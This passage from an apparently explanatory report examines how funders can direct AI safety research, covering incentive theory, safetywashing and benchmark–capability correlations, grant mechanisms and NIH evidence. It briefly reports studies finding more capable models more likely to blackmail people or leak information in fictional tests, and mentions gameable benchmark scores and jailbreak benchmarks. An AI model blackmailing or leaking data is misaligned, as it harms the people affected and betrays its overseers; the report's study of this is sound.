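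The foundation can set terms that deter researchers who doubt their own ideas. For a project that costs $1 million, it might pay $700,000 at the start and another $800,000 if an independent team reproduces the main result. A researcher who gives the project a 70% chance of success expects $1.26 million, which more than covers the cost. One who gives it a 20% chance expects $860,000 and doesn't apply. The foundation learns something about what researchers believe without asking them. But overconfident researchers will still apply, and a small group with a good idea may be unable to raise the remaining $300,000 upfront.

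Some applicants, like the developer with the $10 million project, might also have done the work without a grant, in which case the foundation gets no extra safety for its money.

A funder that pays a flat grant faces the hidden effort problem, because once the grant is paid, the researcher's income no longer depends on how hard they work. Interest in the subject, reputation and the hope of another grant still keep many people working hard. The funder could pay for results instead, but good safety projects often fail for reasons nobody controls, so researchers would lose income through bad luck. People who dislike that risk will want higher average pay to accept it.

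### How paying for a score can backfire

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) identified another problem with paying for results, which arises when an agent has several tasks and the principal can measure only some of them. One example is a plan to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, but critics expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing, which the tests did not cover.

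A safety researcher can face the same choice. Suppose a researcher has ten units of effort to divide between raising a model's score on a safety benchmark (a standard test) and understanding why the model fails. Each unit spent on the benchmark raises the score by one point, but nobody can measure the understanding. The work is worth the product of the two efforts, because a higher score is useless if nobody understands what produced it. With no bonus, the researcher spends five units on each. Every $2,000 added to the bonus per point moves one unit of effort from understanding to the benchmark.

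| Bonus per point | Effort on the benchmark | Effort on understanding | Value of the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| $2,000 | 6 | 4 | 24 |
| $4,000 | 7 | 3 | 21 |
| $6,000 | 8 | 2 | 16 |
| $10,000 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

The largest bonus doubles the score and makes the work worthless. A funder looking only at scores would think the bonus had succeeded.

Holmstrom and Milgrom derive a formula for the best bonus. In simplified form, it is

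bonus = (*B*₁ − *k* × *B*₂) / (1 + risk)

*B*₁ is the value of one more unit of effort on the scored task, and *B*₂ is the value of one more unit on the unscored task. *k* is how much unscored effort the researcher gives up for each extra unit of scored effort. The risk term grows with the noise in the score and with the researcher's dislike of uncertain pay.

In the example, *k* is 1 because total effort is fixed. At an even split, one more unit of either kind of effort is worth 5, so the best bonus is zero. But if the researcher would rather spend two units on the benchmark and eight on understanding, the work is worth only 16, and a bonus that moved the researcher to an even split would raise its value to 25. A bonus also does more good if the tasks help each other, which makes *k* negative. For example, the researcher might learn why the model fails by running the benchmark.

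Under stricter assumptions, Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that fixed pay is best even for an agent who does not mind risk. They assume that the agent can move effort freely between tasks and that the job is worth nothing without the unmeasured task. They also assume that the agent will do some work without a bonus and does not care how that work is divided. On a fixed wage, such an agent will divide effort as instructed, but any bonus for the measured task draws all the effort there. Measuring that task more accurately does not help, because the loss comes from neglecting the unmeasured task.

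Many safety researchers fit most of these conditions. They chose the field because they care about it, and they can easily spend an afternoon on either a benchmark or a puzzle. The last condition fits less well, because researchers also want jobs and publications. If employers and journals reward high scores, a flat grant doesn't change that. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that a principal can encourage a task by making the alternatives less attractive, as employers do when they restrict outside work. A funder could similarly stop counting papers at renewal and offer longer grants, so that grantees have less need to publish quickly.

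Strong incentives are safer when the funder can give the measured and unmeasured tasks to different people. One team could earn a fee for each confirmed security flaw it finds in a model, while another studies the causes on a fixed salary. This would not work if only the people who find the flaws could explain them.

The theory fits some evidence from other industries. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite studies of electronics companies, which found that the best predictor of whether a company employed its own sales staff or used independent agents was how hard it was to measure individual sales. They also cite fast-food chains, where franchise owners keep at least 90% of sales but managers of company-owned restaurants typically get no explicit bonus. These comparisons were not experiments, and none involved research, where output is even harder to measure.

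### Are safety benchmarks measuring safety?

Even work that raises safety benchmark scores may not improve safety. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested whether models score better on safety benchmarks simply because they are more capable. If they do, a developer could raise its safety scores by training a bigger model, and a funder paying for the scores would be paying for capability research.

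They first gave each model a capability score. They collected results on 12 tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics for 27 base models and 26 chat models (versions trained to hold conversations), then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of test results that varies most between models. For chat models, this one combination accounted for about 71% of the variation across the tests.

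Next, Ren and colleagues ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely the rankings matched. A correlation of 100% means the two orders are identical, 0% means no relationship, and a negative figure means more capable models tend to score as less safe. They treat anything below 40% as low. For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. The table gives some of their results for chat models.

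| What the benchmark tests | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Answering questions about long texts, used in research on supervising very capable AI | QuALITY | 89% |
| Recognising everyday moral considerations | ETHICS | 82% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81% |
| Giving answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 79% |
| Treating groups equally in decisions such as loans | Discrim-Eval | 33% |
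| Resisting jailbreaks (prompts that get around safeguards) written by people | Human Jailbreaks | −31% |
| Not repeating the user's opinion back to them | Sycophancy | −67% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −88% |

"Safetywashing" found that about half of the safety benchmarks it studied were closely tied to capability. The choice of measure mattered even within one topic. A model is well calibrated if it is right 70% of the time when it claims to be 70% sure. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, combines calibration error with a term that improves as the model gets more answers right. Across language models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while calibration error alone had a correlation of only 20.1%.

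A safety property can be important even if scores on its benchmark correlate highly with capability. Truthful answers are useful, but if bigger models give them anyway, a safety funder has less reason to pay for that improvement. A low correlation is not enough to show that a benchmark is good, because a test that measured only noise would also be unrelated to capability.

Ren and colleagues recommend reporting every new safety benchmark's correlation with capability. They are sceptical of relying on researchers to compare safety methods on the same model, because such norms have eroded when a benchmark became popular. A funder, however, can enforce same-model comparisons by making them a condition of the grant and refusing to count any gain that comes from switching to a stronger model.

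Later studies support the warning about choosing measures, but they also cast doubt on broad statements about "safety benchmarks". In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested up to 22 models on four benchmarks for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with tools). One of these, R-Judge, asks a model to decide whether records of an agent's actions are unsafe. Balanced accuracy on R-Judge had a correlation of 0.71 with scores on a standard knowledge test, but the share of harmless records that models correctly cleared had a correlation of only 0.16 with those scores.

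R-Judge's main score is also easy to exploit. A program that labels every record unsafe scores 0.69, higher than five of the 21 models with valid results, even though all five can tell safe records from unsafe ones to some degree. A bonus tied to that score could pay researchers to make their models worse at telling them apart.

Small samples can mislead too. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.64 between two safety measures in a sample of seven models, which looked like a trade-off, but the correlation was 0.02 with 18 models. They also found that more capable models were more likely to blackmail people or leak information in fictional scenarios, but the correlation weakened from −0.44 with 21 models to −0.16 with 40. Ren and colleagues' sample of 26 chat models is larger than many, but the models date from 2024 or earlier and are much weaker than today's.

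*Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026) found a similar split between measures among eight agents that operate phones. General capability had a correlation of 0.906 with one safety measure and 0.239 with another. Eight agents are too few for either figure to be precise, but both figures come from the same agents.

On some newer tests, more capable models score barely higher on safety. *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026) examines how 15 models apply abstract human rights to people's actual circumstances. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability but slightly lower on avoiding harm. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.61 points higher than Gemini 3 Flash on capability but only 0.11 points higher on avoiding harm. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on AI agents, concludes that capability and safety are only partly correlated. It reports that safety training reduced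 agents' vulnerability much more than growth in general capability would predict, which is encouraging for anyone paying for such training.

Some negative correlations between capability and safety result from how researchers build the safety score. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) found that the most capable models often scored lower on safety in tests of biological risk. But half of that score came from getting questions about dangerous biology wrong, so a model that learned more biology would look less safe even if it refused as many harmful requests. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) gives a reason to count knowledge. GPT-5 could be judged worse than the much older GPT-2 because it can produce harmful outputs, such as weapon designs, that GPT-2 cannot. A funder that pays for higher safety scores still needs to know whether a model scored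 well because it lacks dangerous knowledge or because it behaves well.

### Safety research that speeds up capability

A project can do well on a benchmark unrelated to capability and still help developers build stronger systems. A funder could account for this by subtracting the harm done by faster progress:

net benefit = direct reduction in danger − (months of acceleration × value of a month)

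Gan values a month at about 8.3% of the total hazard when three labs race, which gives a rough estimate of the harm from accelerating capability. If a project reduced the hazard by 5% but sped up capability by half a month, the acceleration would cancel about 4.2 points of that reduction, leaving a net benefit of less than 1%. With about 18 days of acceleration, the project would have no net benefit. Under a common rule on the pace of research, a month is worth only about 0.25%, so the half-month project would keep nearly all its benefit. Funders should therefore be more cautious about dual-use safety research while developers are racing.

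These figures depend on Gan's assumptions, and nobody can confidently predict half a month of acceleration. The formula is more useful for deciding what to ask applicants. For example, if developers would have made the same discovery three months later, the project deserves credit for only three months of extra safety and blame for only three months of extra capability. The harm may also be smaller if the researchers can share their results with safety teams without publishing a method for better training.

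There is also a case against a large discount. Bryan and Teodoridis (2024), in *Balancing market innovation incentives and regulation in AI*, say there is growing evidence that more complex models may be easier to align and interpret. If stronger models make safety research much more productive, the gain in safety could outweigh the harm from some acceleration. Gan's model allows for this by letting the knowledge gained from a month of safety research depend on how capable AI models are. Ren and colleagues would answer that scale improves truthfulness but also adds knowledge useful for weapons, so a more capable model is not necessarily safer.

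Discounting work that developers could sell still seems sensible. Bryan and Teodoridis suggest that companies competing to make better coding assistants may produce more controllable AI as a by-product. Where that is true, developers already have a commercial reason to pay for the work. A charity that funds the same work risks both speeding up AI capabilities and replacing money the companies would have spent.

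### Why researchers crowd into the same problems

Researchers left to choose their own topics tend to crowd into popular ones, even if every project is real safety work. *On the Direction of Innovation* (Hopenhayn and Squintani, 2021) shows how this can happen when researchers receive the full value of what they discover. Each researcher considers their own chance of solving a problem but ignores how working on it reduces everyone else's chance.

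Suppose two researchers can each work on a popular problem worth 3 or a neglected one worth 1.5. A researcher working alone on either problem has a 3/8 chance of solving it. If both work on the same problem, they partly duplicate each other's work, so their combined chance of solving it is only 1/2. Each is equally likely to get the reward.

If both researchers choose the popular problem, each expects a reward of 1/2 × 1/2 × 3, or 0.75. Moving to the neglected problem would give 3/8 × 1.5, or about 0.56, so neither moves. Together they produce 1/2 × 3, or 1.5, but they would produce 3/8 × (3 + 1.5), or about 1.69, if they split up. Half of the second researcher's expected reward on the popular problem is taken from the first one's.

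Crowding too many researchers onto the same problem wastes more value when they can move to other problems later. A valuable problem left unsolved now can be solved later, so there is less need to put everyone on it at once. But a researcher who waits may lose it to someone else. In the version of Hopenhayn and Squintani's model where researchers cannot move, the best allocation produces up to about 20% more value than competition does. Hopenhayn and Squintani argue that the losses from competition can be much larger when researchers can move. Both findings come from a model with assumed parameters.

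Patents do not correct this, because they reward solutions and nobody owns the unsolved problems. The analysis assumes a fixed number of researchers. That is reasonable for AI safety over a year or two if, as Coefficient Giving says, there are more promising projects than people to work on them. The analysis also assumes that every discovery pays its inventor in proportion to its value to society. This is less realistic for safety, where some valuable findings earn nothing, so the distortion is probably worse there.

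Ease can distort the choice of research projects as much as popularity can. Bryan and Lemus (2017), in *The direction of innovation*, find that firms race towards easy but less valuable projects, and also choose difficult projects where they can keep more of the benefit. Correcting this requires a policy that accounts for inventions people could have made but didn't. Patents and prizes depend only on what someone did invent, so they can produce the right amount of research in the wrong areas.

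More money can make the problem worse. *R&D Competition and the Direction of Innovation* (Bryan, Lemus and Marshall, 2022) describes how higher rewards attract more firms, and the extra competition pushes each one towards projects it can finish quickly. In its example, a vaccine is worth 10 and an easier drug is worth 6, but each loses half its value if the other comes first. Inventing the vaccine first produces a total value of 13 (10 + 3), compared with 11 (6 + 5) for the reverse order. With enough firms in the race, some will still work on the drug first, because a firm that keeps working on the vaccine risks being late for both.

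Bryan and colleagues fitted this model to data on firms' Covid-19 projects from the first half of 2020. They estimate that 74% more firms would have worked on vaccines under the best allocation, and 17% more on new compounds. Most of the vaccine gap arose because firms could not earn the full social value of a vaccine, but part of it would have remained even if they could. These estimates use real project choices, but the best allocation is calculated from the model rather than observed.

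The same pressure could affect AI safety as its funding grows. If a thousand new researchers compete for the same jobs and conference places, finding another jailbreak is less risky than spending three years on a theory of how AI systems form goals. This prediction comes from the model, and none of these studies tested it on safety researchers. It also depends on rewards going mainly to whoever finishes first, so a funder that pays people for years to work on slow problems would weaken the effect.

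Moving research to universities would not be enough, because academics respond to incentives too. Bryan and Teodoridis note that academics choose projects partly based on which journals might publish the work, how it will affect their reputation and whether they can get grants. As knowledge grows, academics also specialise more narrowly and may never consider some approaches.

Funders can create a similar problem by supporting only established methods. Bryan and Teodoridis give the example of nuclear power. Engineers in the 1950s were studying dozens of reactor designs, but by 1962 the US Atomic Energy Commission accepted applications only for "proven reactor concepts". Light water reactors came to dominate the industry, although experts at the time did not consider them the most promising design for safety or efficiency. A safety funder that backs only agendas with a record of published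 results could make the same mistake.

### Ways of choosing what to fund

Unlike a prize committee, a grant programme can consider projects that nobody has done yet. How well it uses what it learns about them depends on how it chooses among them.

In ordinary peer review, researchers write proposals, experts score them, and the funder supports the highest-scoring ones until the money runs out. Experts can spot technical mistakes and say whether someone has already done the work, but they learn much less about how strongly applicants believe in their ideas or what those applicants would do without the money.

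Averaging scores also favours low-risk proposals. A proposal with scores of 7, 7 and 7 beats one with 9, 9 and 2, although the second may be the better bet if the funder can tolerate some failures. Applicants learn to propose what reviewers already like, or work they have half finished. Ren and colleagues write that researchers may also present capability work as safety work to appeal to grantmakers, and that papers from well-known safety teams tend to count as safety research by default. A funder can reduce the advantage of well-known teams by hiding applicants' names, though in a small field reviewers can often guess them.

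In a partial lottery, reviewers reject the weak proposals, accept any that are clearly outstanding, and draw lots among the rest. New Zealand's Health Research Council has awarded some grants by lottery. The idea is that reviewers can often tell a good proposal from a bad one but not the 20th best from the 40th. If their ranking of the middle group is mostly noise, a draw loses little and saves time. It also gives unfashionable topics a fair chance once they pass the first stage, and gives applicants less reason to polish a proposal that is already good enough.

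A lottery lets the funder find out whether its grants work, though not which proposals are best. Because chance decides who wins, the funder can later compare winners with losers and attribute any average difference to the grant. Applicants can game a lottery by submitting several versions of the same idea, so the funder needs to limit entries. It also needs to screen out dangerous projects before the draw, including dual-use projects with a large possible downside.

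The Survival and Flourishing Fund's S-process asks evaluators how much good each additional dollar would do, so they cannot just rank the applicants. Suppose one evaluator has $400,000 to allocate and gives these values to each $100,000 for two groups:

| Applicant | First $100,000 | Second $100,000 | Third $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 10 | 6 | 2 |
| Group B | 8 | 7 | 3 |

The money goes first to A (10), then twice to B (8 and 7), then to A again (6), so each group gets $200,000. A simple ranking would have put A first and might have given it the full $300,000 it asked for, although the last $100,000 would have done little good. With several evaluators, a computer simulation combines their answers and takes into account what one evaluator has already given a group when working out what another should give. The funders decide how much influence each evaluator has. A project that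 one evaluator values highly can get funding even if the others are unenthusiastic.

The S-process shows where extra money stops being useful, which an ordinary score does not. An evaluator gains nothing by inflating every number, because only the comparison between groups affects how that evaluator's share is spent. But an evaluator who expects colleagues to support group A can pretend to value it less and save their own share for a favourite. If every evaluator does this, nobody funds A. Discussion among the evaluators and publishing their answers afterwards should help. Evaluators also need to know how much a group could usefully spend, and their best source is often the group itself, which has a reason to exaggerate.

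Funders can avoid some of this guesswork by waiting until the work is finished and paying for what turned out to be valuable. Unlike most prize sponsors, they don't have to describe the winning result in advance, so they can reward a discovery nobody expected. Researchers who believe in their ideas have a reason to start without convincing a committee. They still need money to live on, so someone has to lend it to them or buy a share of the future payment. Investors who do either also reveal which projects they think will succeed.

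Paying for research after it is done works only if researchers trust the funder to pay once it already has the benefit of the work. The value of the work can still be hard to judge, because nobody sees the accidents that a safety method prevented. A judge who relies on citations will reward popularity, which gives researchers a reason to promote their work instead of improving it.

A more serious problem with paying afterwards is that researchers are paid when a risky project succeeds but not charged when it does harm. Suppose a project has a 50% chance of doing $10 million of good and a 50% chance of doing $20 million of harm by speeding up a dangerous capability. On average, it does $5 million of harm. But if the funder pays the full value of good results and nothing for bad ones, the researcher expects to receive $5 million. To avoid encouraging such projects, the funder would have to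 consider the harm they risked as well as their results. Estimating that risk brings back much of the guesswork that paying afterwards was supposed to avoid.

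## Does money change what scientists work on?

Money can change what scientists work on, but the change is usually small, expensive and limited to a few years. Most of the evidence comes from medical research, where funders keep records of who applied for which grant. For AI safety, the data so far are mainly counts of applications and awards.

### The price of changing topic

In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) studied how scientists respond when the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) sets money aside for particular topics. NIH lets most applicants propose their own projects, but in a targeted call it reserves roughly $2–3 million for a narrow subject, such as brain tumours in children.

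Myers needed to measure how far each call was from a scientist's earlier work, and used an algorithm that compares two texts by the topics they share. Within one text, a topic's weight is

weight = *λ* × √(1 / *f*)

Here *λ* rises with the number of times the topic comes up in the text, and *f* is how common the topic is across all texts. For each topic, the algorithm multiplies its weight in one text by its weight in the other, then adds up the products. Both weights include the topic's rarity, and their product is proportional to 1/*f*. A shared topic that is a hundred times rarer than "vaccines" therefore adds a hundred times as much to two papers' similarity if they mention it just as often.

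Myers could then compare how much money each call offered, how far it was from a scientist's work, and whether the scientist applied. If scientists pass up large grants to stay close to their own subject, changing subject must have serious drawbacks for them. Myers estimates that getting a scientist to change subject by one standard deviation, a typical difference between projects, takes a fourfold increase in expected grant money.

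One standard deviation is a small change of topic, between projects that most outsiders would call the same job. The appendix to *The Elasticity of Science* gives the example of a scientist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys. A very similar next project would be to test a dengue vaccine in the same species. A project one standard deviation further away would be to test a DNA vaccine, again in rhesus monkeys, against the monkey relative of HIV.

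The fourfold increase is in *expected* money, so a funder could in principle achieve it without larger grants. Raising an applicant's chance of winning from 10% to 40% increases the expected payout as much as quadrupling the grant. A funder that wants people to leave their field might therefore do better to invite a few of them to apply for money they will probably get than to run a large open contest.

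Myers (2019), in *Scientist led or mission oriented*, estimates that scientists would need to expect roughly $4 million to change their research by 30%, which is more than NIH awards under any of its common grants. Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018) quotes an earlier version of the study, which estimated that changing research by one standard deviation would cost an extra $1 million a year.

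Changing fields can require new laboratory equipment, and a single piece often costs more than $100,000. Scientists also lose the use of specialised knowledge, and many prefer their own subject. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), similarity to past work affects who applies for a grant far more than the size of the grant does. Being in the top 1% for similarity has about 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile.

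These prices come from a model of scientists' choices, not an experiment, and they could be too high. NIH staff told Myers that they use targeted calls to fill gaps in what they fund. Scientists may have neglected those subjects because they thought them dull or unlikely to work, and the model could count some of that reluctance as part of the cost of moving to a distant subject.

Myers has stronger evidence on what happens after a scientist wins a grant. Limits on NIH's budgets gave some applicants with equally good proposals different chances of funding. Because those limits were unrelated to how good or willing the scientists were, comparing these applicants isolates the effect of the grant. Winners published more than losers, and their papers were closer to the aims of the call. Both effects faded after four to five years.

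Myers finds that targeted grants attract more productive scientists, which may more than offset the extra cost. But those scientists would otherwise have worked on something else, so part of the funder's gain is another field's loss. For someone who thinks AI safety is badly neglected, moving scientists from other fields is the purpose of the grant.

At $4 million each, the $1.85 billion that philanthropic funders expect to give to AI safety in 2026 would redirect about 460 scientists. This estimate is rough, partly because the $4 million also pays for the research itself. Computer scientists may be easier to redirect, since they can keep most of the same tools when they move from making models more accurate to finding out why they fail. But they may also be turning down jobs at companies that have just raised tens of billions of dollars, which is not usually true of biologists deciding whether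 to answer an NIH call.

### Targeted grants and open grants

European studies find even less evidence that targeted grants change what their winners work on. Mancuso and Broström (2026), in *Do mission-oriented grant schemes shape the direction of science*, studied targeted calls by the Swedish Foundation for Strategic Research. They measured how closely scientists' publications matched each call, then used difference-in-differences to compare how much that match changed among winners, rejected applicants and similar scientists who had not applied.

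Applicants moved towards the topic of the call more than non-applicants did, but winners moved no more than the applicants the foundation rejected. One possible reason is that writing a proposal gives people ideas and collaborators that they keep even if they lose, which would mean a funder can redirect people it never pays. Another is that the applicants were already heading towards the topic, in which case the funder may be paying people for a move they would have made anyway. Mancuso and Broström do not claim to have separated these explanations.

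RoRI's *Does targeted research funding reshape research landscapes* compared targeted and open grants in Norway and Switzerland. It found no clear evidence that targeted grants led to larger or more sudden changes of topic. Papers that credited a targeted grant had a distinctive focus, but the same researchers' publications as a whole shifted much less. So a funder that counts only the papers crediting its grants will overestimate how much it has changed researchers' work. For example, a researcher who publishes three safety papers with a grant but drops three others is doing no more safety work than before.

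RoRI's comparison shows only a correlation, because researchers choose which kind of grant to apply for. It also covers only publications, and the programmes called "targeted" had very different aims. Myers's budget comparison is better evidence of causation. Together, the studies suggest that a targeted grant leads researchers to do some work on its topic while the grant lasts, but that using funding to get them to change fields permanently is much harder.

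### The cost of being a newcomer

Scientists who change fields may do less influential work. In *The Pivot Penalty in Research*, Hill, Yin and colleagues (2025) found that the impact of research falls as researchers move further from their previous work. They found this "pivot penalty" across fields, career stages and funding arrangements, among more and less productive researchers, and in work on Covid-19.

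That pattern alone doesn't prove that moving causes the loss. Researchers whose work has stalled may be more likely to move, and they might have had less impact whatever they worked on. Covid-19 helps test this because it gave many researchers a reason to move that was unrelated to how their careers were going, though they still chose whether to move.

The penalty matters less to a safety funder than to a university department, because the funder is not paying for academic impact. If a newcomer is half as productive in AI safety as in their old field, the move is still worthwhile if the safety work is more than twice as valuable. But the funder should expect weak results at first, and a two-year grant may pay for the learning and end just before the useful research begins.

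Recruiting people before they specialise may not avoid the penalty, because it appears early too. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) finds a penalty for PhD applicants who want to switch discipline. Those who get in are less likely to graduate, and no more likely to produce exceptional work. This is again an association, because students who switch may differ from other students in ways not recorded in admissions data.

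### Longer grants and more freedom

*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) compares two ways of funding biomedical researchers in the US to see whether the terms change what scientists try. A standard NIH grant usually lasts three to five years, pays for a defined project and is hard to renew after a failure. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a nonprofit, chooses "people, not projects". It typically funds them for five years and renews at least once. The first review is lenient, and researchers who are not renewed get two more years of funding while they look for other support.

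Azoulay and colleagues compared 73 scientists whom the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes but depended on ordinary grants. They followed the HHMI scientists up to 2006. MIT News describes another comparison group of 92 scientists with a special NIH award for highly promising projects.

| Outcome after appointment | HHMI scientists relative to early-career prize winners |
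|---|---|
| All papers | 39% more |
| Papers among the most cited 1% | 96% more |
| Papers cited less than the scientist's previous worst | 35% more |

The keywords on the HHMI scientists' papers also changed more and were newer. The scientists had both more hits and more flops, which suggests that they took larger risks. If HHMI had only picked rising stars, one would expect more hits but not more flops.

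HHMI did not choose people at random, so Azoulay and colleagues gave more weight to prize winners who resembled its appointees. They used each person's record to estimate *p*, the chance that HHMI would have appointed them, and weighted each prize winner by *p*/(1 − *p*). A prize winner with a 50% chance gets a weight of 1, while one with a 10% chance gets 0.11.

This supports a causal conclusion only if the records capture whatever the selectors saw in the candidates, which Azoulay and colleagues call a strong assumption. HHMI also gave its scientists generous budgets and prestige, and may have attracted better students to their labs. The results therefore favour the HHMI package as a whole, but cannot show how much of the effect came from HHMI's patience.

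The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) gave its scientists long, flexible funding and did not tell them what to study. Such funding seems to help people move beyond their usual research, but they choose the new direction. A safety funder could offer HHMI's terms to people who already want to work on safety. Someone mainly interested in making models more capable might use the same freedom to find new ways of doing that.

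### What happens to a topic after a prize

Scientific prizes may draw people into a topic without paying them to switch. Jin, Ma and Uzzi (2021), in *Scientific prizes and the extraordinary growth of scientific topics*, studied 405 prizes awarded about 2,900 times between 1970 and 2007. They linked each winner to every topic on which the winner had published at least ten papers, giving 11,539 topics in 19 disciplines. They matched each topic with five others from the same discipline that had grown at the same rate over the previous ten years.

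Ten years after the prize, the winning topics had 40% more papers a year than the matched topics and 37% more new entrants. About 46% of the entrants were publishing for the first time. The winning topics also gained 47% more of their discipline's most cited scientists. Growth was stronger when the prize came with money or rewarded recent work.

Jin and colleagues describe their test as non-causal. Juries are experts, and they may give prizes to topics that are about to take off. The researchers checked whether funding explained the growth in a subset of 2,853 topics with NIH grants, and found that funding levels were about the same before and after the prize. This makes funding a less likely explanation, but it doesn't address whether juries are good at predicting which topics will grow.

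Even if prizes cause the growth, the 37% could overstate how many people they bring in. Suppose two topics attract 100 newcomers each, and a prize persuades 10 people to choose one over the other. The counts become 110 and 90, a gap of 22%, although the prizewinning topic grew by only 10%. This would matter in a small field like AI safety, where a prize for one agenda might take most of its recruits from another. The prizes studied were also mainly honours for past achievements, which work differently from a prize for solving a stated problem.

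### Did the Alignment Project redirect anyone?

The Alignment Project, a pooled fund hosted by Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), is the clearest recent test of demand for safety grants. It started in July 2025 with more than £15 million. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that new partners brought the total to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI.

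The first round drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. UK AISI shortlisted 101, helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets, and funded 60, or at most 7.5% of applications. If those 60 projects received the whole £27 million, they would average £450,000 each. The true average may be lower, because UK AISI planned to open a second round in summer 2026.

Some grantees seem to come from outside the field. Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are economists who study how rules and information affect behaviour, and their project applies tools from that research to controlling AI systems. Eva Silverstein, a theoretical physicist at Stanford, is working with Surya Ganguli on a training method she had already helped develop. The grant will pay for them to test it at a larger scale and see whether it makes AI systems easier to steer.

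Both projects fit what Myers found. The researchers applied tools they already knew to a new problem, which is a much smaller change than retraining. But another grantee, LawZero, a nonprofit founded by Yoshua Bengio, was already developing AI that would be safe by design, so its grant expands existing safety work. The announcement does not specify how many of the 60 were new to alignment research.

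The 800 applications show that many people would like money for alignment research, but not how many changed direction to get it. Some applicants already worked on alignment, and others could describe work they were already doing in the call's terms. Some winners would have found the money elsewhere. Rejected applicants may have gone back to their earlier work, although the Swedish results suggest that some will have moved towards the topic despite being rejected.

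The cost of redirecting researchers depends on how many would have worked on alignment anyway. Suppose, with invented figures, that 30 of the 60 teams already worked on alignment and 15 others would have started without the grant. The fund would then have redirected 15 teams, at £1.8 million each if it spent the full £27 million. The other 45 grants could still be good value if they let those teams do more.

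UK AISI could find out more by using its own records to compare everything the 60 winners and the 41 shortlisted but unsuccessful teams published before and after the award. If the winners shifted further towards alignment, that would be some evidence that the money mattered, but it would not be conclusive, because reviewers presumably chose the stronger teams and 41 is a small group. Drawing lots among the borderline proposals in a later round would make the comparison fairer.

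### How fast can the field absorb money?

A larger budget doesn't buy more research if the number of capable researchers stays the same. Suppose funding rises by 50% in a field with 100 researchers. If only 10 people join and all the money goes on pay, average pay rises by about 36% (1.5 ÷ 1.1), while the workforce grows by 10%. Higher pay may eventually attract more people, but Myers's results suggest that established scientists respond slowly.

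Grants compete with salaries at AI companies, and charities are unlikely to outbid those companies. A researcher who leaves a charity for a company's safety team still works on safety, so the field need not shrink. But the public loses someone who could criticise the company freely, and the charity has to train a replacement.

Companies can also reassign staff without persuading them to apply for anything, as Anthropic did when it moved technical staff to safety work. They keep their employer, colleagues and access to the company's systems, which removes many of the obstacles to switching that Myers describes. The pivot penalty may still apply to them, and the company can move them back just as easily. Changing a company's incentives might therefore shift more people in a month than a grant programme does in a year, but with less assurance that they will stay.

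**Compute and access to models.** Outside researchers often need more computing power than a university can provide. The Alignment Project, whose backers include Amazon Web Services, pays for compute as well as staff. Nvidia's pledge of compute for British research averages $50 million a year, more than the Alignment Project's entire fund. Researchers also need access to the models themselves. They can study openly released models in detail, but they need a company's permission to study the training or inner workings of its private models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft all support the Alignment Project, but UK AISI did not promise grantees access to unreleased models in its announcement.

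Newcomers need mentors to tell them which problems matter and which ideas have already failed. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* suggests that such connections help. PhD applicants who changed disciplines faced an admissions penalty, but it was about three quarters smaller when they had a recommendation from someone who publishes in the new discipline. The authors call this evidence suggestive, since stronger applicants may find it easier to get such a letter. It also comes from PhD admissions in general, not AI safety.

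Training new mentors takes years. If 100 experienced researchers can each supervise two newcomers a year, and newcomers need three years before they can supervise others, there will be only 200 places a year for the first three years, however much money arrives. Philanthropic funding is growing much faster than the supply of mentors. Paying experienced researchers to spend more time teaching could relieve the shortage sooner than offering more places to newcomers, although it would take those researchers away from their own projects in the meantime.

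**AI systems as researchers.** The limits on people matter less if AI systems can do more of the safety research. Doubling the number of experienced safety researchers would take years, but a funder could buy compute to run AI systems, which can switch topics without giving up a laboratory or reputation. A large developer could expand safety research this way by moving a small share of its compute from other work. If Anthropic doubled safety's share of its research compute from the 6% it estimated in July, it would need less than a fifteenth of the compute it uses for everything else.

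Gan's race model measures safety research in compute and assumes no limit on the number of people available to do it. That assumption is unrealistic for a lab whose researchers have to design and run every experiment themselves, but it becomes more realistic as AI systems take over the work. How realistic it becomes depends on how much of the work people still have to check. If checking takes 20% of the time on a project and AI makes everything else instant, the project goes at most five times as fast.

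Checking is also harder in safety research than in most fields, because the AI system doing the work may have the faults the research is meant to find. LawZero's Alignment Project grant supports a system that might help, in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them in language people can read. Until such methods prove reliable, a funder buying compute will also need to pay for people who can tell whether the results are right. These are the same experienced researchers whom newcomers need as mentors and companies want to hire.

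## When do prizes and purchase guarantees work better than grants?

Prizes and purchase guarantees work better than grants when a funder can recognise success but cannot predict who will achieve it. If the funder already knows which team is best, a grant usually costs less, because the team doesn't have to raise its own money or bear the risk of failing. Most AI safety research probably suits grants better, since nobody can describe in advance what a solution would look like. Exceptions include proofs that software can check, methods for finding flaws that a sponsor has planted in a model, and some security tools.

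### How big does a prize have to be?

Suppose a team has a 10% chance of solving a problem and would spend $1 million trying. A $10 million prize would pay the team $1 million on average, which only covers its costs. If the prize is smaller, the team should expect to lose money.

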